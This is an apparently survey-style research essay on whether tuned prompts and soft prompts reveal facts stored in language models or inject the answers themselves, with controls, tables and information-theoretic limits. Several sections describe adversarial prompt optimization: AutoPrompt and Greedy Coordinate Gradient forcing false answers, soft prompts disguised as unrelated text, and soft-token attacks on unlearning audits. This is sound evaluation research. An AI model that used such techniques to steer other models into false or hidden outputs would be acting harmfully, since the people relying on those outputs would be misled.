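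new V = old V − step size × gradient of the loss

Each step updates every vector, without a shortlist or extra forward passes. For each relation, Zhong and colleagues went through 800 training facts ten times in batches of 16, for a total of 500 updates.

In the two-number example, a step of 0.25 times the gradient moves the trigger from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.25) and raises the probability of "Florence" from 5 to 13.6 percent. The gradient at the new point is (1, 1), so a second step moves the trigger to (1.75, 1.5) and raises the probability to 21 percent. No token has this embedding, and it already gives "Florence" a higher probability than any of the three tokens does.

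The result also depends on where the search starts, because the loss has many local minima, points where every small step raises the loss even though it is lower elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues therefore also tried starting from LAMA's templates. For "[X] is … citizen", the prompt becomes "[X] V₁ … V₂", with V₁ starting as the embedding of "is" and V₂ as the embedding of "citizen". Starting from the templates gave their best overall result, about 6 points above AutoPrompt on LAMA, though some of the gain came from patterns in the training facts.

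A hybrid method called PEZ uses a soft search to look for a hard prompt. It keeps a set of free vectors, replaces each one with the nearest real token, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the free vectors. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PEZ on yes-or-no reading questions with T5-small, an early Google model. The best soft prompt reached 62 percent accuracy, while PEZ reached 38 percent, the same as no prompt. This was one test on a very small model, and the search apparently failed to settle on a solution, so the result doesn't rule out the approach.

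### A soft prompt can do one task and read like another

Since soft prompts have no words, a natural way to read one is to list the token nearest to each vector. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading this can be. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, and at the same time pulled each prompt toward an unrelated text:

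total loss = task loss + γ × distance from the chosen text

The distance is the average squared distance between the prompt's vectors and the embeddings of the text's tokens, and γ sets how much it counts. The researchers used 62 texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences from a large collection of text. The model was GPT-2 Large, from 2019.

On average, the prompts were between 0.6 and 2.3 percent less accurate than unrestricted soft prompts of the same length. Their nearest tokens still matched the chosen text almost word for word on four of the five tasks, with overlap scores of at least 94 percent. The score on the fifth task was 86 percent. One prompt sorted news by topic with 89.2 percent accuracy, though its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated the sentiment of film reviews, and its nearest tokens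 formed a line of computer code.

Khashabi and colleagues also pulled prompts toward correct descriptions of the tasks. These prompts did no better than those pulled toward unrelated texts, losing about 1.6 percent on average compared with 1.5 percent. The loss shrank with larger models, and on one task it fell from 1.2 percent for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 percent for the largest.

Part of the explanation is that each token has only one embedding, but infinitely many points lie closer to that embedding than to any other token's. These points are all translated to the same word, yet the model's many layers can respond to them quite differently.

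Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts, so their result doesn't show how often an ordinary search produces one. It does show that a prompt's nearest tokens are not evidence of what it does. That weakens an argument in *EmbedGrad* (2025), whose method starts from a written prompt and adjusts its embeddings. After tuning, every vector was still closest to its original word, which the paper interprets as a sign that the prompt kept its meaning. Khashabi and colleagues' prompts nearly meet the same criterion while performing unrelated tasks. For the same reason, an OptiPrompt vector that started as "citizen" and stayed nearby may no longer prompt the model for citizenship.

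A better test is to replace the vectors with their nearest tokens and measure how well the prompt still works. Patel and colleagues report that this removes the whole benefit of a soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that in models that process images as well as text, the nearest tokens or image patches kept most of the improvement. So whether a soft prompt is readable seems to depend on the model and the task.

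Researchers can also train a model to describe soft prompts. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of soft prompts and written task descriptions. Given a soft prompt for sorting sentences about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, their translator listed all five instruments but added a harp, a cello and a banjo. Used as prompts, the translator's descriptions kept 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance on average. The descriptions are relevant but miss most of what makes the soft prompts effective, so researchers can't yet rely on them to tell whether a soft prompt contains a question about Dante's birthplace or a hint about Florence.

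### Three choices that decide what success means

AutoPrompt searches for tokens, while OptiPrompt searches for vectors. A researcher can read a token prompt to look for the answer in it, though hints are easy to miss, as "consecrated" shows. Vectors make the search easier, but they can also hold far more information that the model lacks. Five tokens from BERT's vocabulary can convey at most about 74 bits. Five vectors of 768 numbers, at the usual 32 bits per number, can hold more than 120,000 bits, although the model could not use them all. Identifying one answer from the whole vocabulary takes only about 15 bits, so in principle even a token prompt can encode it.

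Researchers must also decide how many facts share a prompt. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt find one prompt for each relation, and it has to work for hundreds of subjects. Such a prompt can favor common answers, but it can't succeed just by making "Florence" probable, because that answer would be wrong for most people. A prompt for a single fact can succeed that way, whether or not the model connects Florence with Dante.

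Some methods fall between these two. Youssef and colleagues describe several in which a second model, or a small added component, learns to rewrite each question before the main model receives it. Each question gets its own prompt, but the rewriter learns from many facts.

Searches also differ in whether they use the answer they are supposed to reveal. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt use the correct objects of their training facts, then test the prompt on different facts. If the test includes Dante, the search has never used his birthplace, although it may have learned which birthplaces are common. A search for a single fact usually has no other facts to learn from, so its objective has to include the answer. Yin and colleagues search this way but add a constraint meant to preserve the question's meaning.

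When a search optimizes a prompt for a given answer, a high probability for that answer is weak evidence that the model stores the fact, because the search was designed to raise that probability. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of searching for an input that makes a question-answering model reply "Joe Biden". The search may well find one, but that input will probably be neither fluent nor a description of Biden. Running the same search with a false answer, such as Naples for Dante's birthplace, would serve as a control.

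## When one prompt is tuned on many facts, does it recall them or learn them?

AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt test a prompt on facts that the search never used, so a correct answer would seem to come from the model. On that reasoning, OptiPrompt revealed many facts that earlier prompts had missed. Zhong and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy on LAMA at 31.1 percent with the handwritten templates, 42.2 percent with AutoPrompt and 47.6 percent with OptiPrompt. (Shin and colleagues reported slightly more for AutoPrompt, probably because they used a different vocabulary.) OptiPrompt's score rose to 48.1 percent with ten vectors instead of five, and to 48.6 percent when the search started from the handwritten templates. On LAMA-UHN, the subset without names that hint at the answer, that last version scored 38.4 percent, compared with 21.8 percent for the templates.

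Jiang and colleagues described better prompts as a way to tighten the lower bound on what a model knows. This works only if facts about some subjects don't help predict facts about others. Learning that Dante was born in Florence, for example, should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it fails for many of LAMA's relations.

### Guessing from the training facts alone

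They fitted two simple statistical models to the facts that AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt use for tuning. Neither involves a language model. One always gives the most common object for the relation, and it scored 17.3 percent on LAMA. (The 22.0 percent that Jiang and colleagues calculated for this strategy is higher, probably because it uses the most common answers in LAMA itself.)

The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also looks at the words in the subject's name. It picks the object with the highest score:

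score(object) = P(object) × P(word 1 | object) × P(word 2 | object) × …

Suppose 70 training facts about manufacturers have Honda as the object and 20 have Chevrolet. The word "Chevrolet" appears in the names of 18 of the 20 Chevrolets and none of the Hondas. The classifier adds one to every count, so that a new word doesn't reduce the score to zero. "Chevrolet" is then about 19 times as probable in the name of a Chevrolet as in the name of a Honda. For the Chevrolet Impala, this outweighs Honda's lead of 70 to 20, so the classifier predicts Chevrolet even if the training facts never mention an Impala.

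Naive Bayes scored 24.6 percent on LAMA. It identified 62.0 percent of manufacturers, compared with 8.9 percent for always guessing the most common one. On the relation "member of", it scored 59.6 percent, partly because it had learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Such patterns don't help with capitals, where nearly every subject has a different object, and the classifier scored 0.3 percent on those relations.

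### Searching a network that stores nothing

These results show that guessing is possible, but a prompt search might not find the patterns that guessing relies on. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran the same searches on networks that could not recall any facts.

For the random-model control, they kept BERT's architecture but replaced all its parameters with random numbers, so any success beyond chance must come from the tuning. For the random-embedding control, they replaced only the token embeddings and kept the trained layers above them. They also fine-tuned both networks, training the parameters themselves, to see how many facts a more flexible learner could predict.

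The table shows accuracy in percent. The figures for the two random networks are averages of the results that Zhong and colleagues report for each relation.

| Method | Trained BERT | Random embeddings | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 25.8 | 21.0 |

OptiPrompt got 16.6 percent of facts right from a network that contained no facts. Almost all of that score (15.9 points) came from prompts that made the network give the most common answer. The main exception was the relation for languages spoken, where the network answered English for some people and French for others and was right 25.3 percent of the time. In a separate test on a smaller set of facts, OptiPrompt scored between 16.9 and 19.9 percent on random versions of four models.

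Neither control gives a reliable count of guesses. Searching a random model is harder than searching a trained one, so a search may miss patterns that it would otherwise use. AutoPrompt's score of zero is an example. Among its prompts for the trained BERT, Zhong and colleagues found six relations for which the prompt produced the most common training answer more than 95 percent of the time. One was the prompt for musical instruments, "[X] playingdrum concertoative electric …", which leads BERT to answer "piano". The search needs only to find the right words in a trained model, which already connects words like "concerto" with "piano", but a random model has no such connections.

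The random-embedding control keeps more of BERT, but BERT uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to score possible answers, so replacing them disrupts both steps. It also removes everything BERT has learned about names. A prompt tuned on birthplaces might lead the trained BERT to answer "Rome" for anyone with an Italian-sounding name, but a network with random embeddings can't recognize such names unless it learns to from the tuning facts. For these reasons, both controls probably understate how much BERT can guess with tuned prompts.

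Subtracting the control score from the original one would still be wrong, because some facts are both stored and easy to guess, and subtraction would remove them along with the guesses. It would leave 28.3 percent (48.6 minus 20.3), which is less than BERT scored with the untuned templates.

The idea for these controls came from research on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe really reads that information or simply learns the task from its training examples. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gives each word a fixed but random label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. They defined selectivity as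 the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorizing words, so its result is weaker evidence about the activations.

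Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that random labels produce a task unlike natural language, one that a pure memorizer solves best. They proposed controls that change the model's representations, and the random-model control follows their approach. The random-embedding control is closer to Hewitt and Liang's, but it randomizes the inputs and keeps the answers. This suits LAMA better. Memorizing training facts doesn't help with new subjects, so the risk comes from patterns such as "Chevrolet" in a car's name. Zhong and colleagues wanted to detect these patterns, and random answers would have destroyed them.

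### Easy facts and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues also used their controls to divide LAMA's 34,039 facts. They called a fact easy if Naive Bayes or either of the two fine-tuned random networks predicted it correctly, and hard otherwise. The table shows the trained BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | All facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) | Gain over handwritten, hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
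| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 | – |
| LPAQA | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 | 1.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 | 2.4 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 | 8.7 |

AutoPrompt's gain over the handwritten templates was 11.1 points on all facts, and most of it disappears when the easy facts are left out. OptiPrompt's gain falls from 17.5 points to 8.7. These are averages over relations, not facts, so the figures for easy facts are somewhat erratic. The single easy fact for the relation "capital of" counts as much as all 791 easy facts about manufacturers.

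Results for individual relations show that some prompts had mainly learned the most common answer. AutoPrompt's prompt for musical genres, one of its greatest successes, got 96.1 percent of the easy facts right but only 0.3 percent of the hard ones, because it almost always produces "jazz". Its prompt for the positions that athletes play got 100 percent of the easy facts right and none of the hard ones. OptiPrompt also scored over 90 percent on the easy facts about genres, but it got 24.0 percent of the hard ones right, so it had learned more than the most common answer.

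Much of AutoPrompt's remaining gain comes from citizenship, the relation with the faulty handwritten template. AutoPrompt gained 43.1 points on the hard facts for that relation, but an average of only 1.4 points on the hard facts for the other 40, where OptiPrompt gained an average of 7.9.

A prompt that makes BERT name a country instead of a nationality may help it recall facts it stores. Tuning can fit a prompt to the kind of answer the test requires as well as to the answers that are common. For example, the handwritten prompt "Snowdon is located in …" led BERT to answer "Wales", which is true, but the answer LAMA counted as correct was a continent. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both led it to name the wrong continent, Antarctica, which was the most common answer in the training facts. Still, across the hard facts for that relation, OptiPrompt got 50.7 percent right, compared with 3.0 percent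 for the handwritten prompt.

OptiPrompt's score of 33.0 percent is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what BERT stores, even for the hard facts alone. Suppose that a prompt answers 33 of 100 hard facts correctly. The model might store only 25 of them, in which case the prompt could have recalled 20 and guessed the other 13. Or the model might store 60, of which the prompt recalled 33 and missed 27.

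BERT can still guess some hard facts because the split removes only what three particular models could predict. The trained BERT has other clues, including what it learned about names, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that there may be ways to predict the hard facts from the training data. The prompt can also miss facts that BERT stores. For the manufacturer of the SNES-CD, a game console, BERT gave the correct answer, Sony, with LPAQA's prompt but answered IBM with AutoPrompt's and OptiPrompt's. On some relations, tuning lowered accuracy overall. The hard score also leaves out any easy facts that BERT stores, which is a further problem if it is used as an estimate for the whole of LAMA.

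### How much does the prompt decide by itself?

Another way to detect guessing is to remove the subject from the prompt. If BERT gives much the same answers to "[MASK] was born in …" as to prompts about real people, the wording mostly determines its answers. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, using the larger BERT with handwritten, LPAQA and AutoPrompt prompts. For all three kinds, the distribution of answers without a subject correlated above 0.6 with the distribution for real subjects in more than half of the relations.

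They also built WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations as LAMA in which every object of a relation occurs equally often. With the handwritten prompts, BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4 percent on LAMA to 16.5 percent on WIKI-UNI. BERT kept giving the same popular answers. Its five most frequent predictions for each relation covered 52 percent of the questions, but the five most common correct answers covered only 8 percent.

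Cao and colleagues concluded that prompts score better on LAMA when they fit its distribution of answers, rather than when they retrieve facts better. Their most convincing example is the relation for where a person worked. "x used to work in y" scored 11.0 percent, while "x was born in y", which states a different relation, scored 40.3 percent.

However, some of the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. WIKI-UNI has more uncommon objects than LAMA, and BERT may simply store fewer facts about them. A prompt can also fit the distribution better because it elicits the right kind of answer. The citizenship template fits LAMA's answers badly because it elicits the wrong kind, and correcting it doesn't amount to guessing.

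*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reduced this second problem by restricting the smaller BERT to objects of the right type. It then measured the accuracy of always giving the answer that BERT favors when the prompt has no subject.

| Prompt | Accuracy on LAMA | Accuracy on WIKI-UNI | Always giving the prompt's favorite answer, LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 37.1 | 20.0 | 5.2 |
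| LPAQA | 38.1 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 | 20.6 | 13.5 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.4 | 23.1 | 16.5 |

OptiPrompt's advantage over the handwritten prompts shrinks from 12.3 points on LAMA to 3.1 on WIKI-UNI, and AutoPrompt's shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.6. This agrees well with the results for hard facts. The WIKI-UNI figures may slightly understate the advantage of the tuned prompts, since a preference for common answers lowers their accuracy when every answer is equally common.

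The preference for common answers can also hide stored facts. Xu and colleagues subtracted the activations a prompt produces without a subject from those it produces with one. After this correction, BERT's answer for the developer of iChat changed from Intel to Apple. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) reduced the preference during tuning in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, and accuracy rose. So a search can find prompts that favor common answers less and bring out more facts.

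Prompt searches that don't use gradients can also favor common answers. Zhong and colleagues found that LPAQA had changed "[X] has the position of …" to "[X] has the position of a …". Adding "a" raised the share of subjects for whom BERT answered "bishop" from 9.5 to 50.9 percent. "Bishop" is the correct answer for 27.3 percent of them.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, examined how such effects change comparisons between models. On the relation for languages spoken, the larger BERT scored from 3.9 to 65.4 percent across prompts with the same meaning. The researchers ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of relations. When they also chose prompts and names at random, the most common ranking appeared only 5.5 percent of the time. Averaging over several prompts and names raised this to 68.5 percent, but it doesn't remove the guesses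 that all the prompts share. They left out tuned prompts because tuning adds parameters and unknown correlations.

### Controls on newer models

Researchers do not appear to have repeated the random-model or random-embedding control for tuned prompts on current models, so the figures above describe BERT and similar models from 2018 and 2019. Larger models store more facts, but they may also be better at using patterns in names and answers, so the share of guesses could have risen or fallen.

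Controls remain common in research on probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as a baseline for interpreting a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a useful variant. Its probes use the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two open models from 2024, to predict whether the model will succeed at a task. Because success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, one control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. A control probe can then learn how often each position leads to success, but not on which questions the model succeeds. All 50 real probes did better than their controls.

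A similar control for prompt search would shuffle the birthplaces among the people in the training facts. Florence would remain as common as before, but the link between names and places would disappear. A prompt tuned on the shuffled pairs could still learn that the answer should be a city and which cities are common. Comparing it with a prompt tuned on the real facts would show how much the correct pairs add.

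Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, ran a related experiment, training a model's parameters instead of a prompt. They used Pythia-410M, a small open model, and taught it the capitals of made-up countries, which it could not already have known. They first trained copies of the model on different material, then taught every copy the same new facts as plain statements, such as "The capital of X is Y". They then asked for those facts in two forms that the training had not used, including "- Capital of X:".

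| Earlier training | Later accuracy on the two new forms |
|---|---|
| Other capitals, as statements only | 1.2% |
| Other capitals, in five forms | 98.5% |
| Wrong capitals, in a question-like form | 68.1% |
| Currencies, in two forms | 94.4% |

Training on wrong capitals made the model much better at recalling facts it learned later, even though the wrong capitals could not have taught it the right ones. Training on other facts can therefore improve recall without supplying the answers. This supports a more favorable view of tuned prompts than the random controls do, but the experiment doesn't show how much of OptiPrompt's gain on BERT came from better recall.

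The closest work on real facts is *Beyond Reasoning*, in which Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more probable. They rewarded each correct answer to a factual question, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. On different questions from the same collection, accuracy rose from 30 to 46 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 35 to 50 percent for the much larger Qwen2.5 72B.

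Yang and colleagues argue that the training brought out facts the models already stored. They removed every test question about a fact in the training data, and found that the original models could usually produce the newly correct answers within 256 attempts. Neither point rules out guessing. Shin and colleagues also kept LAMA's facts out of their training data, and their prompts still learned which answers were common. A model with only a 1 percent chance of guessing an answer would produce it at least once in 256 independent attempts about 92 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues' test questions are more varied than LAMA's 41 relations, so patterns in the answers probably help less, but the main experiments include no control that would measure how much they help.

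Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a more general way to distinguish bringing out an ability from teaching a new one. They measure how much useful information a model absorbs from *n* training examples:

excess description length = total loss on the examples, each measured before the model trains on it − *n* × average loss on new examples after training

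With random labels, the result is close to zero, because nothing in the training examples helps with new ones. Teaching a model a new ability should require it to absorb more information than bringing out an existing one. Researchers could apply the same measure to the vectors of a soft prompt, but a low value alone would not establish recall, because a prompt needs very little information to learn that French is the most common native language in LAMA.

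## When a prompt is tuned for one fact, can the prompt supply the answer?

AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt never used the answers they were tested on, but a search for the best prompt for a single fact must use that fact's answer. For Dante's birthplace, a researcher must tell the program to make "Florence" more probable.

Such a search can succeed by turning an unclear question into one that the model answers from its parameters, or by adding words, such as "Tuscany" or "Florence" itself, that make the answer "Florence" likely whatever the question is. The gradient only estimates which change raises the answer's probability most, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers can ban the answer from the prompt, but related words can still prompt it, as when "consecrated" led BERT to answer "bishop".

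### How much can five tokens convey?

As with BERT, a five-token prompt for LLaMA 2 has room for a one-token answer. Five tokens from the model's vocabulary of 32,000 can convey at most about 75 bits, and the answer needs at most 15. A five-token prompt shared by 1,000 facts has no room for a list of their answers, which could take up to 15,000 bits, so it can only exploit patterns that many of the facts have in common.

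Most answers need far fewer than 15 bits. If the model already gives an answer probability *p*, a prompt has to add −log₂ *p* bits to make it certain, so plausible wrong answers are the easiest to produce. For example, BERT gave Naples a probability of about 15 percent as the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. A prompt would have to add 2.7 bits to make this wrong answer certain, and about 0.2 bits to bring it level with Rome and Florence, which had 17 percent each.

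By the same count, a short list of paraphrases is safer than a search. If a researcher writes 16 paraphrases without using the answer and keeps the one that works best, that choice conveys at most 4 bits. This can still make a lucky guess look like recall, but it isn't enough to pick out an arbitrary word from a vocabulary of 32,000.

These figures are upper limits, and in practice a prompt controls much less of a model's output. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this gap on Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Fort took random 40-token texts and replaced tokens at the beginning, trying the whole vocabulary at each position, to make the model continue with randomly chosen tokens. Reaching a 50% success rate took about 12 replacements for one output token and about 33 for four. On average, controlling each bit of output required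 about 8 bits of input.

At that rate, five tokens convey only about 9 useful bits. That is too few to make the model output an arbitrary token, but enough to produce an answer that already has a probability of about 0.2 percent. The estimate is rough because it comes from one tiny model and the search changed each position only once. A better search might need fewer tokens.

### Which answers can a short prompt reach?

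Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied the same problem with ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system toward a chosen state. They keep a piece of text fixed and put a prompt of at most *k* tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that at least one such prompt can produce:

reachable set = all outputs *y* for which some prompt of at most *k* tokens, followed by the fixed text, makes the model answer *y*

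The model's answer here is its most probable next token. The fixed texts were Wikipedia passages, and the researchers searched for prompts of up to ten tokens. The table shows how often the search succeeded with Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023.

| Target | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next in the passage | 97.2% |
| The 75 tokens the model considered most likely | 89.4% |
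| Tokens drawn evenly from the most to the least likely | 46.4% |

On all three models tested, the success rate was above 97 percent for the true next token and at least 85 percent for the 75 most likely tokens.

Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the evenly sampled tokens for which the search succeeded, the prompt length needed had little to do with the token's initial probability. This is evidence against treating −log₂ *p* as an exact measure of how much prompting a token needs. Initial probability seems to affect whether a search succeeds more than how long a successful prompt must be.

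All of these percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues did prove a limit for a single attention layer, the part of the model in which tokens exchange information. The fixed text pushes the layer's output in a certain direction, and the prompt has to cancel whatever part of that push points away from the target. A target is out of reach if

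size of the unwanted part > *k* × γ

where γ depends on the layer's parameters, the fixed text and the maximum size of the embeddings. Each additional prompt token raises the limit by the same amount. The proof covers one layer, so it doesn't identify answers that a complete model can never give.

Most of the targets were ordinary next words, not the objects of facts, but the result for the 75 most likely tokens is still a serious problem for the existential standard. If the fixed text is "Dante was born in", adding ten tokens can probably make the model continue with Florence, Rome, Naples or any of dozens of other words. A researcher who accepts any string of tokens as a wording would have to credit the model with knowing that Dante was born in all of them.

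### AutoPrompt on false facts

Yin and colleagues measured how often AutoPrompt leads models to give false answers. They used COUNTERFACT, a collection of nearly 22,000 statements with a false object, such as one naming Adobe as the creator of IBM Connections. They added five trigger tokens to each question and used AutoPrompt to update them for three rounds, with the false object as the target. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

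| Model | Plain question | At least one paraphrase | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.1 | 3.0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-J (2021) | 1.4 | 3.8 | 85.7 |
| LLaMA 2 (2023) | 1.3 | 3.3 | 88.4 |
| Vicuna (2023) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 33.1 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that AutoPrompt behaves more like an adversarial attack than a test of knowledge. Their own search, which penalizes changes in meaning, produced the false answers only 3 to 5 percent of the time.

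These success rates are higher than expected from Fort's measurements for five tokens. One likely reason is that the false objects are plausible. Adobe is at least a software company, so a prompt that produces it is easier to find than one that produces a random token.

Vicuna is a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations. It gave the false answers to plain questions about as often as LLaMA 2 did, so its much lower AutoPrompt figure reflects how well the search works on it, not which facts it stores. This would distort any comparison between the two. Let *s* be the share of true facts a model stores, and *f* the share of unstored facts for which the search produces the answer anyway. If the search always brings out stored facts, then:

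measured share = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Suppose both models store 40 percent of the facts in a test and the rates in the table are the right values for *f*. The search would then give an estimate of 93 percent for LLaMA 2 and 60 percent for Vicuna.

A researcher could try to correct for this by solving the equation for *s*:

*s* = (measured share − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

For GPT-2, the denominator is 0.076, so an error of one percentage point in the measured share would change the estimate by 13 points. The correction also assumes that the search produces true answers the model doesn't know as often as it produces false ones. It may produce them more often, because a false answer may have to replace a correct one stored in the model, while an unknown true answer does not. Yin and colleagues did not run AutoPrompt on true facts, so their results include no measured share to correct.

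### Soft prompts can produce text the model never learned

Soft prompts make the problem worse because each vector can carry far more information than a token. The clearest evidence comes from research on unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular information from a trained model. An auditor might test the removal by searching for a soft prompt that brings the information back. If one exists, the removal seems to have failed.

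Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, which Llama 2 could not have encountered in its original training. They compared the original model with a copy trained on TOFU, and with further copies treated with seven unlearning methods meant to remove what that training had added. For each question, they counted how many vectors they had to add to it before the model gave the TOFU answer.

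| Version of Llama 2 7B | Average number of vectors |
|---|---|
| Original, never trained on the authors | 3.07 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 |
| Trained, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Llama 3 8B gave similar results. The counts varied widely across answers, with standard deviations above 3, so the tests could have missed a modest difference. Even if one exists, the audit fails, because the search produced the answers from a model that had never contained them. Its success with an unlearned model is therefore no evidence that the information is still there. When the researchers let the search run longer, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

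The researchers then removed the question and used strings of random characters as targets. One vector could make a model produce 150 characters, and ten vectors could make it produce more than 400. Each character was one of 94 possibilities, or about 6.6 bits, so the single vector supplied roughly 980 bits, about 65 times the amount needed to specify a one-token answer. Some attempts failed, and they restarted some searches up to ten times.

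The vectors themselves may differ depending on whether the model stores the text. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish vectors found on the original model from vectors found on the copy trained on the authors. It learned to separate its training examples but could not reliably classify vectors from the unlearned models.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text one vector can hold. They tuned a separate vector for each text and kept the model's parameters fixed. As the model predicted each token, they gave it the correct preceding tokens. The table shows the length, in tokens, of the longest texts for which the model predicted more than 99 percent of the tokens correctly.

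| Model | Books | Recent fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The books were in Pythia's training data and probably in Llama's, while the fan fiction appeared online after October 2024, too late for any of these models to have trained on it. To measure the vector's contribution, Kuratov and colleagues counted how many more tokens the model predicted correctly with the vector than without it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the vector added 1,094 correct tokens for books and 1,072 for fan fiction, a difference well within the variation between texts.

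For each model, the vector had a roughly fixed capacity in bits. A text fit if its total surprise to the model (the sum of −log₂ *p* over its tokens) was below that capacity, whatever its length. Fewer random words fit than words of ordinary text because each is harder to predict. A vector that can hold 792 tokens of random words can hold far more information than one birthplace requires.

The comparison between books and fan fiction doesn't rule out that storage sometimes makes a search easier. A model may train on a book without retaining its sentences word for word, in which case the book is no more stored than the fan fiction. Texts that appear many times in the training data are a better test.

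### Requiring the prompt to be shorter than the text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, accept that an optimized prompt can produce any output. They therefore limit its length. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ratio = number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly

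They count a text as memorized if the ratio is above 1. They reason that a short prompt can't supply all of a long text, so the rest must come from the model's parameters.

To estimate the length of the shortest prompt, their program starts with five random tokens and improves them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the successor to AutoPrompt. If the resulting prompt produces the text, the program removes one token and searches again. Otherwise, it adds five tokens and searches again. The search may overlook a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio can be too low but not too high.

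On Pythia-1.4B, 47 of 100 famous quotes had a ratio above 1. None of 100 random token sequences did, nor did any sentence from Associated Press articles published after the model was trained. Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data fell between the quotes and the news. A random search without gradients gave the same overall pattern, so the result doesn't depend on gradients being more informative for familiar text.

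The test can also find text that ordinary questions miss. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on TOFU's invented authors and then tried to make it unlearn some of them. After 16 unlearning steps, the model completed none of the targeted answers exactly, but a considerable share of those answers still had a ratio above 1.

One exception is a prompt such as "count from 1 to 1000", which produces a very long output that the model doesn't need to have memorized. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge this case but set it aside because their main concern is copyright in creative works. Their result with paraphrases is harder to dismiss. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the famous quotes, and 11 percent of the paraphrases still passed, although most were presumably not in the training data. The paraphrases may have kept long phrases from the originals, but if they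 didn't, some of these are false positives.

For long passages, the ratio is a much better standard than whether some prompt produces the text. But it can't work for a one-token answer such as "Florence". The shortest possible prompt is also one token, so the ratio can't exceed 1, and the fact fails the test even if the model stores it. A two-token answer can pass only with a one-token prompt, which is too short to contain a question about Dante's birthplace.

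A researcher could count only the added tokens, not the question, as Schwarzschild and colleagues do for chat models. One of their prompts for Llama 2 Chat consists of a fixed request for a famous quote plus two optimized tokens. But with a one-token answer, the prompt could not contain any added tokens. The test would then be the same as asking the original question once, which is the method prompt search was meant to replace.

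Using a whole sentence as the target, such as "Dante was born in Florence", would allow a ratio above 1. But the test would then depend on whether the model has memorized that particular sentence, so the result would be sensitive to the wording of the answer instead of the question. The drop from 47 to 11 percent for paraphrased quotes shows how much exact wording matters. Testing a hundred birthplaces at once would also make the target longer, but the prompt would have to name a hundred people.

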